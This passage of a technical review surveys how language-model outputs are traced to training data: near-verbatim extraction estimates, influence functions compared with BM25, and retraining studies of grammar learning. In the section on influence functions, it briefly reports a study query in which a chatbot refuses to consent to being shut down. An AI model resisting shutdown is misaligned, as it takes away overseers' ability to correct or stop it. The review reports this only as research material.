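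Even a model retrained on the full corpus would therefore probably have failed to complete some of the passages. The researchers didn't train one, so the size of this effect is unknown. If such a model also completed 82% of the first model's passages, exact deletion would have lowered the rate from 82% to 40%, not from 100% to 40%.

The result is also limited because Liu and colleagues tested only the openings of documents, where websites often put standard text. They list 20 examples of passages that survived exact deletion, and most come from templates, such as study guides or pages about surnames. The survival rate might be lower for passages from the middle of a novel, which have fewer near-copies.

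### Near-verbatim extraction

The last column of the table shows that many completions just missed an exact match. After exact deletion, allowing up to five edits raised the completion rate from 40% to 54%. A test that requires every token to be right therefore underestimates how much a model has memorised.

*Extraction* means getting a model to reproduce text it has memorised from its training data. In *near-verbatim extraction*, the output may differ from the original by a few tokens. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured how much more memorised text allowing these differences reveals. They gave models 50 tokens of a training text and compared the next 50 tokens each model generated with the original, allowing up to five edits.

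They also considered more than the single most probable continuation. *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?* (2026), a post by the same researchers, shows why with a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* that begins "They were careless people". Llama 1 13B's most probable continuation, at 14.8%, matches the book except that it ends in an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so a test for an exact match would record a failure. But the model gives the book's exact text a probability of 14.3%, which means it would write it about once in every seven attempts.

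The near-verbatim probability is the sum over all continuations close enough to the original:

P(near-verbatim) = Σ P(continuation | prompt), over all continuations within five edits of the original

No one can calculate this sum in full, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than a trillion ways to change just two tokens in a 50-token passage. Estimating the probability by having the model write many continuations is also slow, because measuring a probability of 0.1% reliably takes about 100,000 attempts per passage.

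Cooper and colleagues use a version of beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once. At each step, the program extends 20 partial continuations with each of their 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the best 20 of the resulting 800. At the last step, it discards only those of the 800 that are more than five edits from the original, then adds up the probabilities of the rest.

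The result is a lower bound because the search may have dropped some near-copies. The search takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts. For the sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, the total probability was at least 71.6%, five times the probability of the exact wording.

The table shows how many of 10,000 Wikipedia passages each method counted as extractable. All of the passages were in the training data of OLMo 2 32B. The methods based on probability required a probability of at least 0.1%.

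| Method | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable continuation only | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most inclusive method found about four times as many passages as the standard exact test. A more lenient method could also produce more false alarms, so Cooper and colleagues tested 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles newer than the training data. The rates for these passages stayed close to zero.

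The difference was also large for *The Great Gatsby*. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 of the 4,324 extractable passages passed the threshold only when the researchers allowed edits. For 1,289 of these, the exact wording had a probability of zero because at least one token was not among the model's top 40. The edits were often trivial, such as a space after a dash. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the book, which would be another case of near-copies contributing to an output.

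### Completion as evidence of memorisation

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, object to the idea that models can complete text they haven't trained on. They count a passage as a member of the training data if the data contains any sequence of the same length within a chosen number of edits of that passage. If that number is high enough, the passage from the Sixth Amendment still counts as a member after the matching text is removed, so completing it is ordinary memorisation.

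The two groups disagree more about terminology than about the evidence. An earlier draft of the deletion paper, which Liu reproduces in the slides, describes completion as strong evidence of membership in a looser sense than the n-gram definition. The objection is also more convincing for the weaker filters than for the strictest one. No copy within nine edits of a passage could have survived the 5-token filter, yet the retrained model still completed 1% of the passages. Those completions had to come from texts more than nine edits away or from patterns like the times table.

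Cooper and colleagues compare training text with similar text written after the training cutoff to separate memory from predictability. They gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of passages from old and new Wikipedia articles. It reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the old passages and about 1.8% of the new ones. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation at this length is therefore what one would expect for unseen text.

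With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and almost zero. The only match among the new passages was text the article had reused from before the cutoff. A long match is therefore much better evidence of memorisation than a short one.

The completions in the deletion experiment were 25 tokens long, which is between these two lengths, and Liu and colleagues didn't compare them with new text. New pages from the same websites would be a baseline. If the model completed new essay advertisements as often as the deleted ones, this would show that it had learned the template and could copy a title, but not that it remembered a particular page.

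Cooper and colleagues applied the same idea to *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B. They compared it with a book by the same author published after the model's training cutoff. They removed quotations of older text from the newer book, then took the highest probability the model assigned to any of its remaining 50-token passages as the limit of what predictability could explain. Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had probabilities above that limit.

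Most of these passages would hardly ever appear in the model's output, because their probabilities are still extremely small. With 100,000 attempts per passage, the model would have at least a 95% chance of writing passages that cover 12.3% of the book word for word, or 18.7% with up to five edits. Searching its outputs for wording from the book would therefore miss most of the text it had memorised.

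## Similar documents and influential documents

Liu and colleagues couldn't tell from their deletions which documents had taught the model a passage. Researchers can use the trained model's gradients to estimate how much each document affects an output, instead of retraining the model once per document. They can then compare the documents with the highest estimates to those that BM25 finds by shared words.

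### From gradients to an estimate

A gradient lists how much the loss on a text would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. An influence function combines two gradients. The gradient of a training text shows how training on that text would move the parameters, and the gradient of the query, the output under investigation, shows how that movement would affect the output.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, derive the estimate from the fact that the training loss has a slope of zero at its minimum. Suppose a text z gets a small extra weight ε, which moves the minimum by Δ. The original loss now has a slope of about HΔ, where the Hessian H is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The added text contributes a slope of ε∇L(z). The two must cancel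 at the new minimum, so:

Δ ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

change in f ≈ −ε × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here f is any measurement of the query, such as the probability of a word. Adding one text to a training set of N texts corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing one to ε = −1/N.

For example, suppose a model with a single parameter, the log-odds of "ran", predicts whether "ran" or "barked" follows "the dog". In its training data, "ran" follows 200 times and "barked" 100 times, so it gives "ran" a probability of 2/3. If one more example of "barked" is added, the gradient of the loss on that example is 2/3, the Hessian is 2/9 and the gradient of the probability of "ran" is also 2/9. The estimated change in the probability of "ran" is −(1/300) × 2/9 × 9/2 × 2/3, or −0.00222, which gives a new probability of 0.66444. Retraining with the added example would give 200/301, or 0.66445.

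With only two examples of "ran" and one of "barked", the same formula gives 0.444, but retraining gives 0.5. The formula is a straight-line approximation, so it is less accurate when a single text makes up much of the evidence for a prediction.

In a model with many parameters, the inverse Hessian can also change which texts rank highest. Suppose almost every text affects one parameter strongly, while only texts about glaciers affect another. The query's gradient is (3, 1), document A's is (2, 0) and document B's is (0, 1), so the dot products with the query are 6 for A and 1 for B. If the loss has a curvature of 100 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, dividing each parameter's contribution by its curvature gives 0.06 for A and 1 for B. The inverse Hessian discounts effects that many texts share, much as IDF discounts common words.

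### What the number estimates

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to invert. Grosse and colleagues replace it with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds the layer's matrix from two smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to two million. EK-FAC then corrects the scale in each direction. Adding a small constant to the curvature, called damping, ensures that an inverse exists.

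The program multiplies the query's gradient by the inverse once, then takes the dot product of the result with the gradient of every candidate text. It still has to calculate all those gradients, so searching a whole corpus takes a lot of compute.

The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum, but developers stop training large models before that. Earlier studies had found that influence functions often predict the results of retraining poorly. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the number more narrowly, as an estimate of how the output would change if someone adjusted the finished model's parameters to fit this text slightly better, with a penalty for moving the parameters far or changing the predictions on other data.

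Grosse et al. (2023) checked EK-FAC against this definition, not against retraining. They expect influence functions to miss how a text contributes to larger changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

One query in the study was a chatbot's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages all shared short token sequences with the query but had little to do with its meaning. One was a news article about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage was a science fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and it shared few tokens with the query. The search covered only a fraction of the pretraining data, so the rest may have contained more influential passages.

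Influence also depended on word order. A training text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the response. BM25 would give both orders the same score.

### Finding the sentence that states a fact

Facts are convenient for testing tracing methods because a reader can check whether a text states one. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-base, a small Google model, on Wikipedia sentences with a name blanked out. They then asked the model about the same facts in template sentences. Each tracing method had to find the Wikipedia sentences that stated each fact. The main results cover facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, so it had probably learned them from these sentences.

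The score was the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A query scores 1 if a correct sentence comes first, 1/2 if the highest correct sentence comes second, and so on. BM25 averaged 0.78 without access to the model. TracIn, which adds up dot products of gradients from several points in training and uses no inverse Hessian, reached 0.62 at best. Comparing the model's internal vectors gave 0.64, and combining this with TracIn gave 0.68.

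The set-up favoured the methods that lost, because they only had to rank a few hundred candidates per query, always including the correct sentences, whereas BM25's score is for ranking the full collection.

However, the queries and the correct sentences often contained the same names. Akyürek and colleagues therefore made a second dataset of invented facts about entities with four interchangeable names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and also varied the wording of the relations. On this dataset, TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. Of each method's top ten sentences, 99.5% were correct for TracIn and 52% for BM25. The dataset also gives better evidence of where the model learned a fact, because the model couldn't have seen the invented facts in pretraining.

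In *FASTTRACK*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) changed only the wording of the queries. They used BM25 to search 10,000 sentences with 100 queries about real facts from the same benchmark, then repeated the search with the queries paraphrased by a program.

| Results considered | Correct with the original wording | Correct after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 83% | 62% |
| Top 10 | 66% | 48% |
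| Top 25 | 49% | 38% |

The facts and the sentences were the same in both searches, so the change in wording caused the whole drop. BM25 also retrieved sentences that didn't support the query. For a claim that a company's network reached more than 100 million visitors a month, its second result gave a figure of over 95 million.

Chen and colleagues' own method uses a language model to judge whether each candidate sentence supports the fact. It achieved an F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.40 for BM25. The method is useful for finding evidence, but the judging model has no information about what the traced model learned from the sentences.

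### Finding the text that changes the prediction

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) separately measured *attribution* (finding a text that states a fact) and *influence* (finding a text that changes the model's prediction). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million passages from C4 and used 5,415 facts as queries, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA".

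TrackStar, a gradient method, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers so that it can store one for every passage. It corrects the gradients with an approximate Hessian that also discounts whatever the queries have in common, such as their template. It then scales every gradient to the same length, because long or unusual passages would otherwise dominate the ranking.

Chang and colleagues measured the influence of each retrieved passage by training the finished model on it for a single step and recording how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged this increase over the top ten passages for each query. The table shows results for searches of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and of all of C4. Gecko is an embedding model.

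| Method | Wikipedia, MRR | Wikipedia, rise in probability | C4, MRR | C4, rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 points | 0.687 | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31 points | 0.636 | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 points | 0.338 | 2.11 points |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding text that stated the fact, but a training step on TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability more than twice as much as a step on BM25's. Even training on the Wikipedia sentences that the dataset lists as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52 points.

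Some of the passages TrackStar retrieved suggest how a text can help without stating the fact. For the query that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of another man named Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the first name. For the query about the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country, the top passage was a listing for a recording by an orchestra from Amsterdam. Shared words still mattered, since 62% of TrackStar's passages contained at least part of the answer. Other results were noise, such as a podcast about comics and films for the query that Cadillac was formed in Detroit.

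The single-training-step test favours TrackStar because it measures something close to what TrackStar predicts. The step moves the parameters roughly in the direction of the passage's gradient, and TrackStar ranks passages by how well that direction suits the query.

It also measures what the finished model would learn from seeing a passage again. If the model learned a fact from a sentence early in training, seeing the sentence again may add little, a problem Akyürek and colleagues call saturation. A small effect at the end of training therefore doesn't show that the sentence had a small effect when the model first trained on it.

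The passages TrackStar retrieved stated the facts more often when the model was larger or had trained for longer. This fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that influential passages for the larger model were closer in meaning to the query.

Good results on a short list of candidates also may not carry over to a full corpus. TRAK, an older gradient method, had an MRR of 0.401 when Chang and colleagues tested it with about 300 wrong sentences per query, but 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million.

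### Two rankings of the same 100,000 documents

Most outputs don't state a fact with a known source, so there is no correct document to look for. Anders and colleagues instead measured how closely rankings by BM25 and by influence agree. They had Google's Gemini write 100 openings, such as "A cat's favorite activity is usually", and checked them by hand. Six small models completed them: OLMo2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and two sizes of GPT-2. Each opening and its completion formed one query.

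The documents were 100,000 random texts from DCLM, cut to 300 tokens. Anders and colleagues ranked all of them for every query, once by BM25 and once by influence, which they estimated with EK-FAC. For the influence ranking, they used the absolute size of the estimated effect, so a text that made the response less likely could rank as high as one that made it more likely.

For OLMo2-1B, the table shows how many of one method's top 100 documents the other method also ranked highly. The figures in the last row are approximate.

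| Part of the other ranking | BM25's top 100 found there by influence | Influence's top 100 found there by BM25 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 11% | 11% | 0.1% |
| Top 1,000 | 34% | 28% | 1% |
| Top 20,000 | 80% | 65% | 20% |

The two methods agree far more than chance would predict, but they share only 11 of their top 100 documents. The figures in the first row must be equal because they count the same shared documents. Further down, BM25's top-ranked documents rank higher by influence than the most influential documents rank by BM25. The pattern was similar for the other models, although for Gemma the difference disappeared beyond about rank 5,000.

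The asymmetry may arise because shared words tend to produce similar gradients, so BM25's top documents also get fairly high influence scores. A document that is influential for another reason may share few words with the query, in which case BM25 can't detect it.

Agreement varied widely between queries. The top three documents were nearly the same for "Renewable energy sources include", but the two sets had no documents in common for "If you look closely, you will notice". This may be because the first query has a definite subject with its own vocabulary, while almost anything could follow the second.

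Anders and colleagues suggest using BM25 to shortlist documents and influence to rank them. In their test, BM25's top documents had higher influence scores than random documents 83% of the time. In the reverse test, the documents with the highest influence scores had higher BM25 scores than random documents only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The first figure makes the shortlist seem more reliable than it is. It shows that influence scores can be used to identify the documents BM25 retrieves, but the shortlist needs to contain the most influential documents. According to the table, BM25's top 1,000 documents would leave out 72 of the 100 most influential. Its top 20,000, a fifth of the collection, would still leave out about 35.

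The main argument for a shortlist is that it saves computing time. Scoring the 100,000 documents for one query took about an hour on 16 GPUs. Anders and colleagues estimate that 1,000 queries and a billion documents would take 20 days on 1,024 newer GPUs, but at the speeds they give, it would take about 2,000 days. OLMoTrace's index for OLMo 2 holds 32,000 times as many documents as the experiment's collection, so the texts from which the model learned a given response were probably not among those ranked.

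### Why agreement can't show which ranking is right

Anders and colleagues did no retraining, so they compared a similarity score with an *estimate* of influence. Either could be wrong about a particular document.

For instance, BM25's third result for "To open the locked door, you'll need" was a text about Scrum, a way of organising software projects. The same text ranked 9,772nd by influence. Chang and colleagues found that irrelevant-looking text can change a prediction and that relevant text can leave it almost unchanged. The Scrum text's irrelevance is therefore not enough to show that the influence ranking is right, although it would lead a reader to prefer that ranking.

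Using a more sophisticated estimator of influence also leaves its relationship to word overlap unclear. With a plain dot product of gradients, 1% of the top 100 documents were also in BM25's top 100, and with EK-FAC this rose to 11%. If EK-FAC is more accurate, the rise suggests that true influence is closer to word overlap than the dot product indicated. But the inverse Hessian resembles IDF, which could make the rankings more alike even if EK-FAC is no more accurate.

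Rankings by lexical overlap and by estimated influence can disagree and both be reasonable. If a model reproduces the Apache licence, BM25 ranks a copy of the licence first. But the model already predicts the text almost perfectly, so each copy's gradient is close to zero and its estimated influence is small, even though the model learned the text from the copies together.

Researchers have to retrain the model without each ranking's top documents to find out which ranking better identifies the text the model learned from. They have done this for small models that learn grammar.

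### Influence by topic and format

Individual influence scores are noisy, but averaging them over many similar documents should remove some of the noise. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this for Olmo 3 7B in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*. They sorted web documents from its pretraining data into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, such as "Social Life, Q&A Forum". They took up to 10,000 documents from each group, 5.68 million in total, and used TrackStar to score them against four benchmarks.

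SocialIQA tests reasoning about social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science. The other two benchmarks test knowledge, one using the social science questions from MMLU and the other using its science and mathematics questions. For each benchmark, Matlin and colleagues averaged the scores within every group, then compared the resulting 576 averages between benchmarks. SocialIQA's averages correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with those of the other three, which correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with each other.

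The "Literature, Customer Support" group had the highest average for SocialIQA, 16 standard deviations above the mean. Its score was negative for the other three benchmarks. The average doesn't account for how many documents a group has, and the largest group in the corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so this group didn't necessarily contribute most to the model's social reasoning.

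The influential text varied in vocabulary. Of the 20 groups with the highest influence scores for SocialIQA, ten were conversational text that often used "I" and "you", and ten were longer explanatory text such as manuals and policies. A search for text that sounds like the benchmark's short stories about people could easily miss the explanatory text.

An earlier version of the paper, *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026), explains that influence scores are only associations, which unlearning can test. Unlearning is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen text. For each of the 24 topics, Matlin and colleagues trained copies of the model to unlearn either text with high influence on a benchmark or random text from the same topic, and repeated this three times. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the model lost after unlearning the influential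 text than after unlearning the random text.

| Benchmark | Median extra loss | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The influence scores clearly passed the test only for SocialIQA. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning random text did slightly more damage.

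Unlearning is also a weaker test than retraining, because a model that has unlearned a text differs from one that never saw it. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", argues that a model's outputs alone can't show whether a text's influence is gone, since skills learned from it may persist in other forms. The accuracy lost in unlearning may therefore understate what the text contributed. The loss may also include damage from the unlearning itself, which the random controls only partly account for.

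The controls also don't show whether influence scores find anything that word counts would miss. Kim and colleagues improved models' scores on a set of benchmarks that included SocialIQA just by choosing documents with similar word frequencies. To test this, a third group of models could unlearn the documents whose vocabulary is closest to SocialIQA's. If they lost as much accuracy as the models that unlearned influential text, a word count would be enough to find text that matters for this benchmark.

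## Learning grammar from sentences that share few words with the test

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence scores or shared words better identify the text that teaches a model English grammar. They deleted sentences chosen by an influence function, by BM25 or at random, and retrained small models from scratch after each deletion.

### Minimal pairs and indirect evidence

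A minimal pair is two nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". *BLiMP*, by Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, generated by filling templates with words from a list of over 3,000. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing therefore scores 50%, and people score about 89%.

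Direct evidence for a construction is a sentence that contains it, and indirect evidence is a sentence that doesn't but still helps a model learn it. For example, one BLiMP sentence is "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", and its ungrammatical partner ends in "itself". The model has to match the pronoun to "patients", not to the nearer noun "couch". Direct evidence would be another sentence with a reflexive pronoun (such as "themselves") after a subject that contains a relative clause. Dai and colleagues give "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" as indirect evidence. Its pronoun also agrees with the subject, but the sentence has no relative clause.

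They took their 15 constructions from an earlier experiment in which deleting all the direct evidence had generally lowered accuracy only modestly. The models must have learned from other sentences too, but that experiment didn't identify which ones.

### Three ways to choose 60,000 sentences

Dai and colleagues trained five models on 2.4 million sentences from English Wikipedia. Each had about 67 million parameters, and they differed only in their random starting values. For each construction, they used some of the BLiMP pairs as queries to select training sentences and kept the rest for testing.

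An influence function needs a quantity that changes smoothly, whereas a model gets each pair either right or wrong. Dai and colleagues therefore used the following loss:

margin = ln P(grammatical sentence) − ln P(ungrammatical sentence)

loss = ln(1 + e^(−margin))

The loss is 0.69 when the model assigns both sentences the same probability and 0.05 when the margin is 3. The slope flattens as the margin grows, so a pair with a margin of 3 has about a tenth as much weight in the selection as a pair with a margin of 0. The selected sentences are therefore mainly those that affect pairs the model gets wrong or separates by only a small margin.

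Hand-written rules, called filters, excluded the direct evidence for each construction. Dai and colleagues then took the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus. They compared these with two other groups of 60,000, also without direct evidence:

- **Random:** for each influential sentence, a random one of the same length and with similarly common words.
- **BM25:** the sentences with the highest scores when the query is all the words in the query pairs.

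Each retrained model had the same starting values as one of the originals and was trained on the remaining sentences in the same order. The random group also controls for the amount of text removed, which Liu and colleagues did not do when they deleted verbatim passages.

### Accuracy after retraining

The table shows average accuracy on the test pairs for eight of the 15 constructions.

| Example pair | Nothing deleted | Random deleted | BM25 deleted | Influential deleted |
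|---|---|---|---|---|
| This goose *isn't / weren't* bothering Edward | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| Craig explored that grocery *store / stores* | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie *suffer / suffers* | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.2% | 64.2% |
| A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed *themselves / herself* | 59.1% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| No man has revealed *more than / at least* 5 forks | 74.6% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 40.1% |
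| *Only / Even* Bill would ever complain | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| *Should I / I should* ever join | 31.0% | 33.0% | 22.8% | 3.7% |
| It's herself who *Karen criticized / criticized Karen* | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones for all 15 constructions and all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

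Deleting the sentences BM25 selected had almost the same effect as deleting random ones. The median extra loss in accuracy was 0.1 points, and for 13 of the 15 constructions the two results were within two points of each other. The exceptions were questions with "ever", where accuracy was 10.2 points lower than with random deletion, and the construction in the last row, where it was 8 points higher. Results for that last construction varied a lot between models.

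This is strong evidence that sharing vocabulary with the test pairs didn't make a sentence useful. But the BM25 query was very broad. BLiMP's templates fill in most words at random, so the query contained many words irrelevant to the grammar, such as "grocery" and "Edward". BM25 also gives rare words more weight than common ones such as "that", which can determine whether the noun should be singular. A search for only the grammatically important words might have found more useful sentences.

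Each construction's influential sentences mattered mainly for that construction. Deleting them lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points compared with the original models, but on any other construction by a median of 0.3 points. The effects spread mainly between closely related constructions. For example, two of the 15 constructions involve agreement between a noun and "this" or "those", one with an adjective in between and one without. These two shared 38% of their influential sentences, and deleting either group lowered accuracy on the other construction by about 8 points.

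A model that simply lacked the relevant knowledge would score about 50% if the sentences were otherwise equally likely, so the very low scores in the last two rows need a different explanation. "I should ever join" has the usual word order of a statement, so a model that hasn't learned where "ever" can occur will probably prefer it to the question. Losses tended to be largest for constructions that the original models had learned poorly (a rank correlation of −0.78 between original accuracy and extra loss). Dai and colleagues accept that, in these cases, the deletions may only have shifted preferences tied to BLiMP's templates.

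Dai and colleagues ran a further test on the five constructions with enough direct evidence, deleting 60,000 randomly chosen direct examples for each. This did less damage than deleting the influential indirect evidence, but the comparison is uneven because the direct examples were a random sample, the indirect ones came from the top of a ranking, and a lot of direct evidence often remained. The extra loss compared with deleting training examples at random was 0.1 points for the construction that lost 13% of its direct evidence, 2.6 points for one that lost 57% and 7.4 points for one that lost 87%. As with copies of the Apache licence, the remaining examples could probably make up for the deleted ones.

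### Shared words and shared structure

Dai and colleagues also measured how much the influential sentences overlapped in wording with the test. The influential sentences had an average BM25 score only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of the random group, depending on the construction, and about half that of the BM25 group.

To measure structural similarity, they split each filter into separate conditions and calculated the share of the structural conditions that a sentence met. The filter for the sentence about patients has two: the verb with the reflexive pronoun must have a subject, and that subject must contain a relative clause. The ESPN sentence meets only the first, so it scores 0.5. The influential sentences met the structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random group, with a range of 1.3 to 62 times.

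That figure covers only 11 constructions and leaves out four others. For three of those, the filter has a single structural condition, so any sentence that meets it is direct evidence. For the fourth, the condition is that the sentence has a subject, and nearly every sentence has one.

The measure also doesn't completely separate structure from wording. Some of the "structural" conditions require particular words, such as "only", "not" or "those". So a sentence can share the one word that matters for the grammar and still get a low BM25 score.

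Some of the indirect evidence is also more like the test sentences than the word "indirect" implies. "It is not positioned to compete with those products" counts as indirect evidence for agreement between "those" and a plural noun only because "products" isn't on BLiMP's list of nouns. The sentence uses the same construction as the test with a different noun, so its influence suggests that the model learned a pattern that applies across nouns, but not that it worked out the pattern from a different construction.

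Before filtering, direct evidence made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences. Dai and colleagues suggest that it may be only a modest part of what the models learn from. However, that share depends on the cut-off. The filter for the sentence about patients matches about 0.01% of the corpus, or a few hundred sentences, which is too few to make up much of a group of 60,000. Among the 100 most influential sentences, direct evidence made up 90% for one construction and 66% to 71% for three others, including the one in the sentence about boys disturbing Natalie.

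### Searching for a known construction

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used retraining differently, to find out whether influence methods retrieve sentences that contain a known construction. They removed all the sentences that a filter matched, trained one model with them and one without, and kept the minimal pairs that only the first model got right. For each of these pairs, they checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the construction. They ranked each sentence by the difference between two scores:

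score = similarity or influence for the grammatical sentence − the same for the ungrammatical one

The table gives results for models with 356 million parameters, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, was the best of the three influence methods on all four constructions.

| Example pair | Accuracy with the construction in training | Accuracy without it | K-FAC's top ten with the construction | BM25's top ten |
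|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are *few / all* cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | lower than K-FAC |
| I'm *not playing / playing* anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% | lower than K-FAC |
| Which *girls ran / ran girls*? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% | about the same |
| The boy hurt *himself / herself* | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |

BM25's perfect score for reflexive pronouns follows from the set-up. The words "the", "boy" and "hurt" add the same amount to both scores and cancel out, so the sentences that contain "himself" rank highest. The filter also identified this construction by its word forms, so any sentence with "himself" counted as correct.

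For "There are few cars", the same subtraction leaves "few", which also occurs in many sentences without "there are". For "I'm not playing anymore", it leaves "not", and most sentences with "not" don't contain a word like "anymore". BM25's result for questions is harder to explain, because the two sentences in each pair contain the same words in a different order and so should have equal BM25 scores.

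Filtering errors also affect these figures. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for "there" missed 22% of the sentences it should have caught, which may be why the model trained on the filtered data still scored 91.3%. For questions, 38% of the sentences the filter matched didn't contain the construction.

### Having a property and teaching it

A method can be good at retrieving sentences that contain a construction and still miss the sentences the model learned the construction from. The test by Sindlinger and colleagues would count all the influential sentences that Dai and colleagues deleted as errors, because a filter had already excluded every sentence it recognised as containing the construction. Yet deleting them lowered accuracy by a median of 12 points more than deleting random sentences did.

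Conversely, a sentence with "himself" counts as correct even if the model would have learned just as much without it. Removing all the reflexive pronouns lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 49.9%, so these sentences mattered as a group. But this doesn't show that the ten BM25 ranked highest mattered more than the others.

Many of K-FAC's apparent errors look like indirect evidence. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but its "his" matches "boy", as "himself" does. Sindlinger and colleagues classified such sentences by the cues they contained but didn't delete them to test their effect.

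Their results also suggest that individual words can matter a great deal. When K-FAC did retrieve a sentence with a reflexive pronoun, the pronoun matched the one in the query 96% of the time. This may be partly because subtracting the two scores emphasises the word that differs. Even so, the low overall similarity that Dai and colleagues found is compatible with heavy reliance on one or two shared words.

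The same experiment also tested facts, such as which city is a country's capital. A model trained on Wikipedia had learned 659 of the 3,221 facts that the corpus reasonably supported. Sindlinger and colleagues then removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of a learned fact, along with other mentions of the rarer names, and trained a new model. It still got 398 of the 659 right. The filter may have missed relevant sentences that used a different form of a name, but the correct answers could also have come from related facts or from how common each answer was.

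### Made-up words and simple templates

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, got less encouraging results when they added sentences to the training data instead of deleting them. They inserted sentences with made-up words into 16 million words of Wikipedia text and trained small models on the combined text. In one test, the model had to prefer "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself". The inserted sentence was either the correct test sentence, a sentence with the same structure but different words ("wug is painting herself") or one with a different structure ("wug judges her work").

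The models learned from exact copies of the test sentences, but for some of the seven constructions tested, they failed to learn from sentences that differed only in their words, even with up to 100 repetitions. Sentences with a different structure rarely helped.

These results are compatible with those of Dai and colleagues because the tasks differ. Oba and colleagues tested whether a model could learn the properties of one new word, such as whether "wug" goes with "herself", from a few sentences. Dai and colleagues tested patterns that the model could learn from tens of thousands of sentences with familiar words. A model might learn the general rule that pronouns agree with their subjects and still be slow to learn the gender of a new name.

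BLiMP also limits what the deletions can show about grammar. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, point out that its templates have little variety and that simple rules can solve many of them. In four of the six sets on subject–verb agreement, the verb comes right after its subject, so bigram counts could be enough. They trained two 5-gram models on transcripts of speech to children, one using words and the other using parts of speech. On about a third of BLiMP's 67 sets, at least one of these models beat a small transformer trained on the same text.

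Dai and colleagues used the same templates to select sentences and to test the retrained models. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect word sequences that are useful for these templates rather than a general rule of grammar. They also didn't check a sample of the influential sentences by hand, so the filters may have missed some direct evidence, making the indirect evidence look more important than it was.

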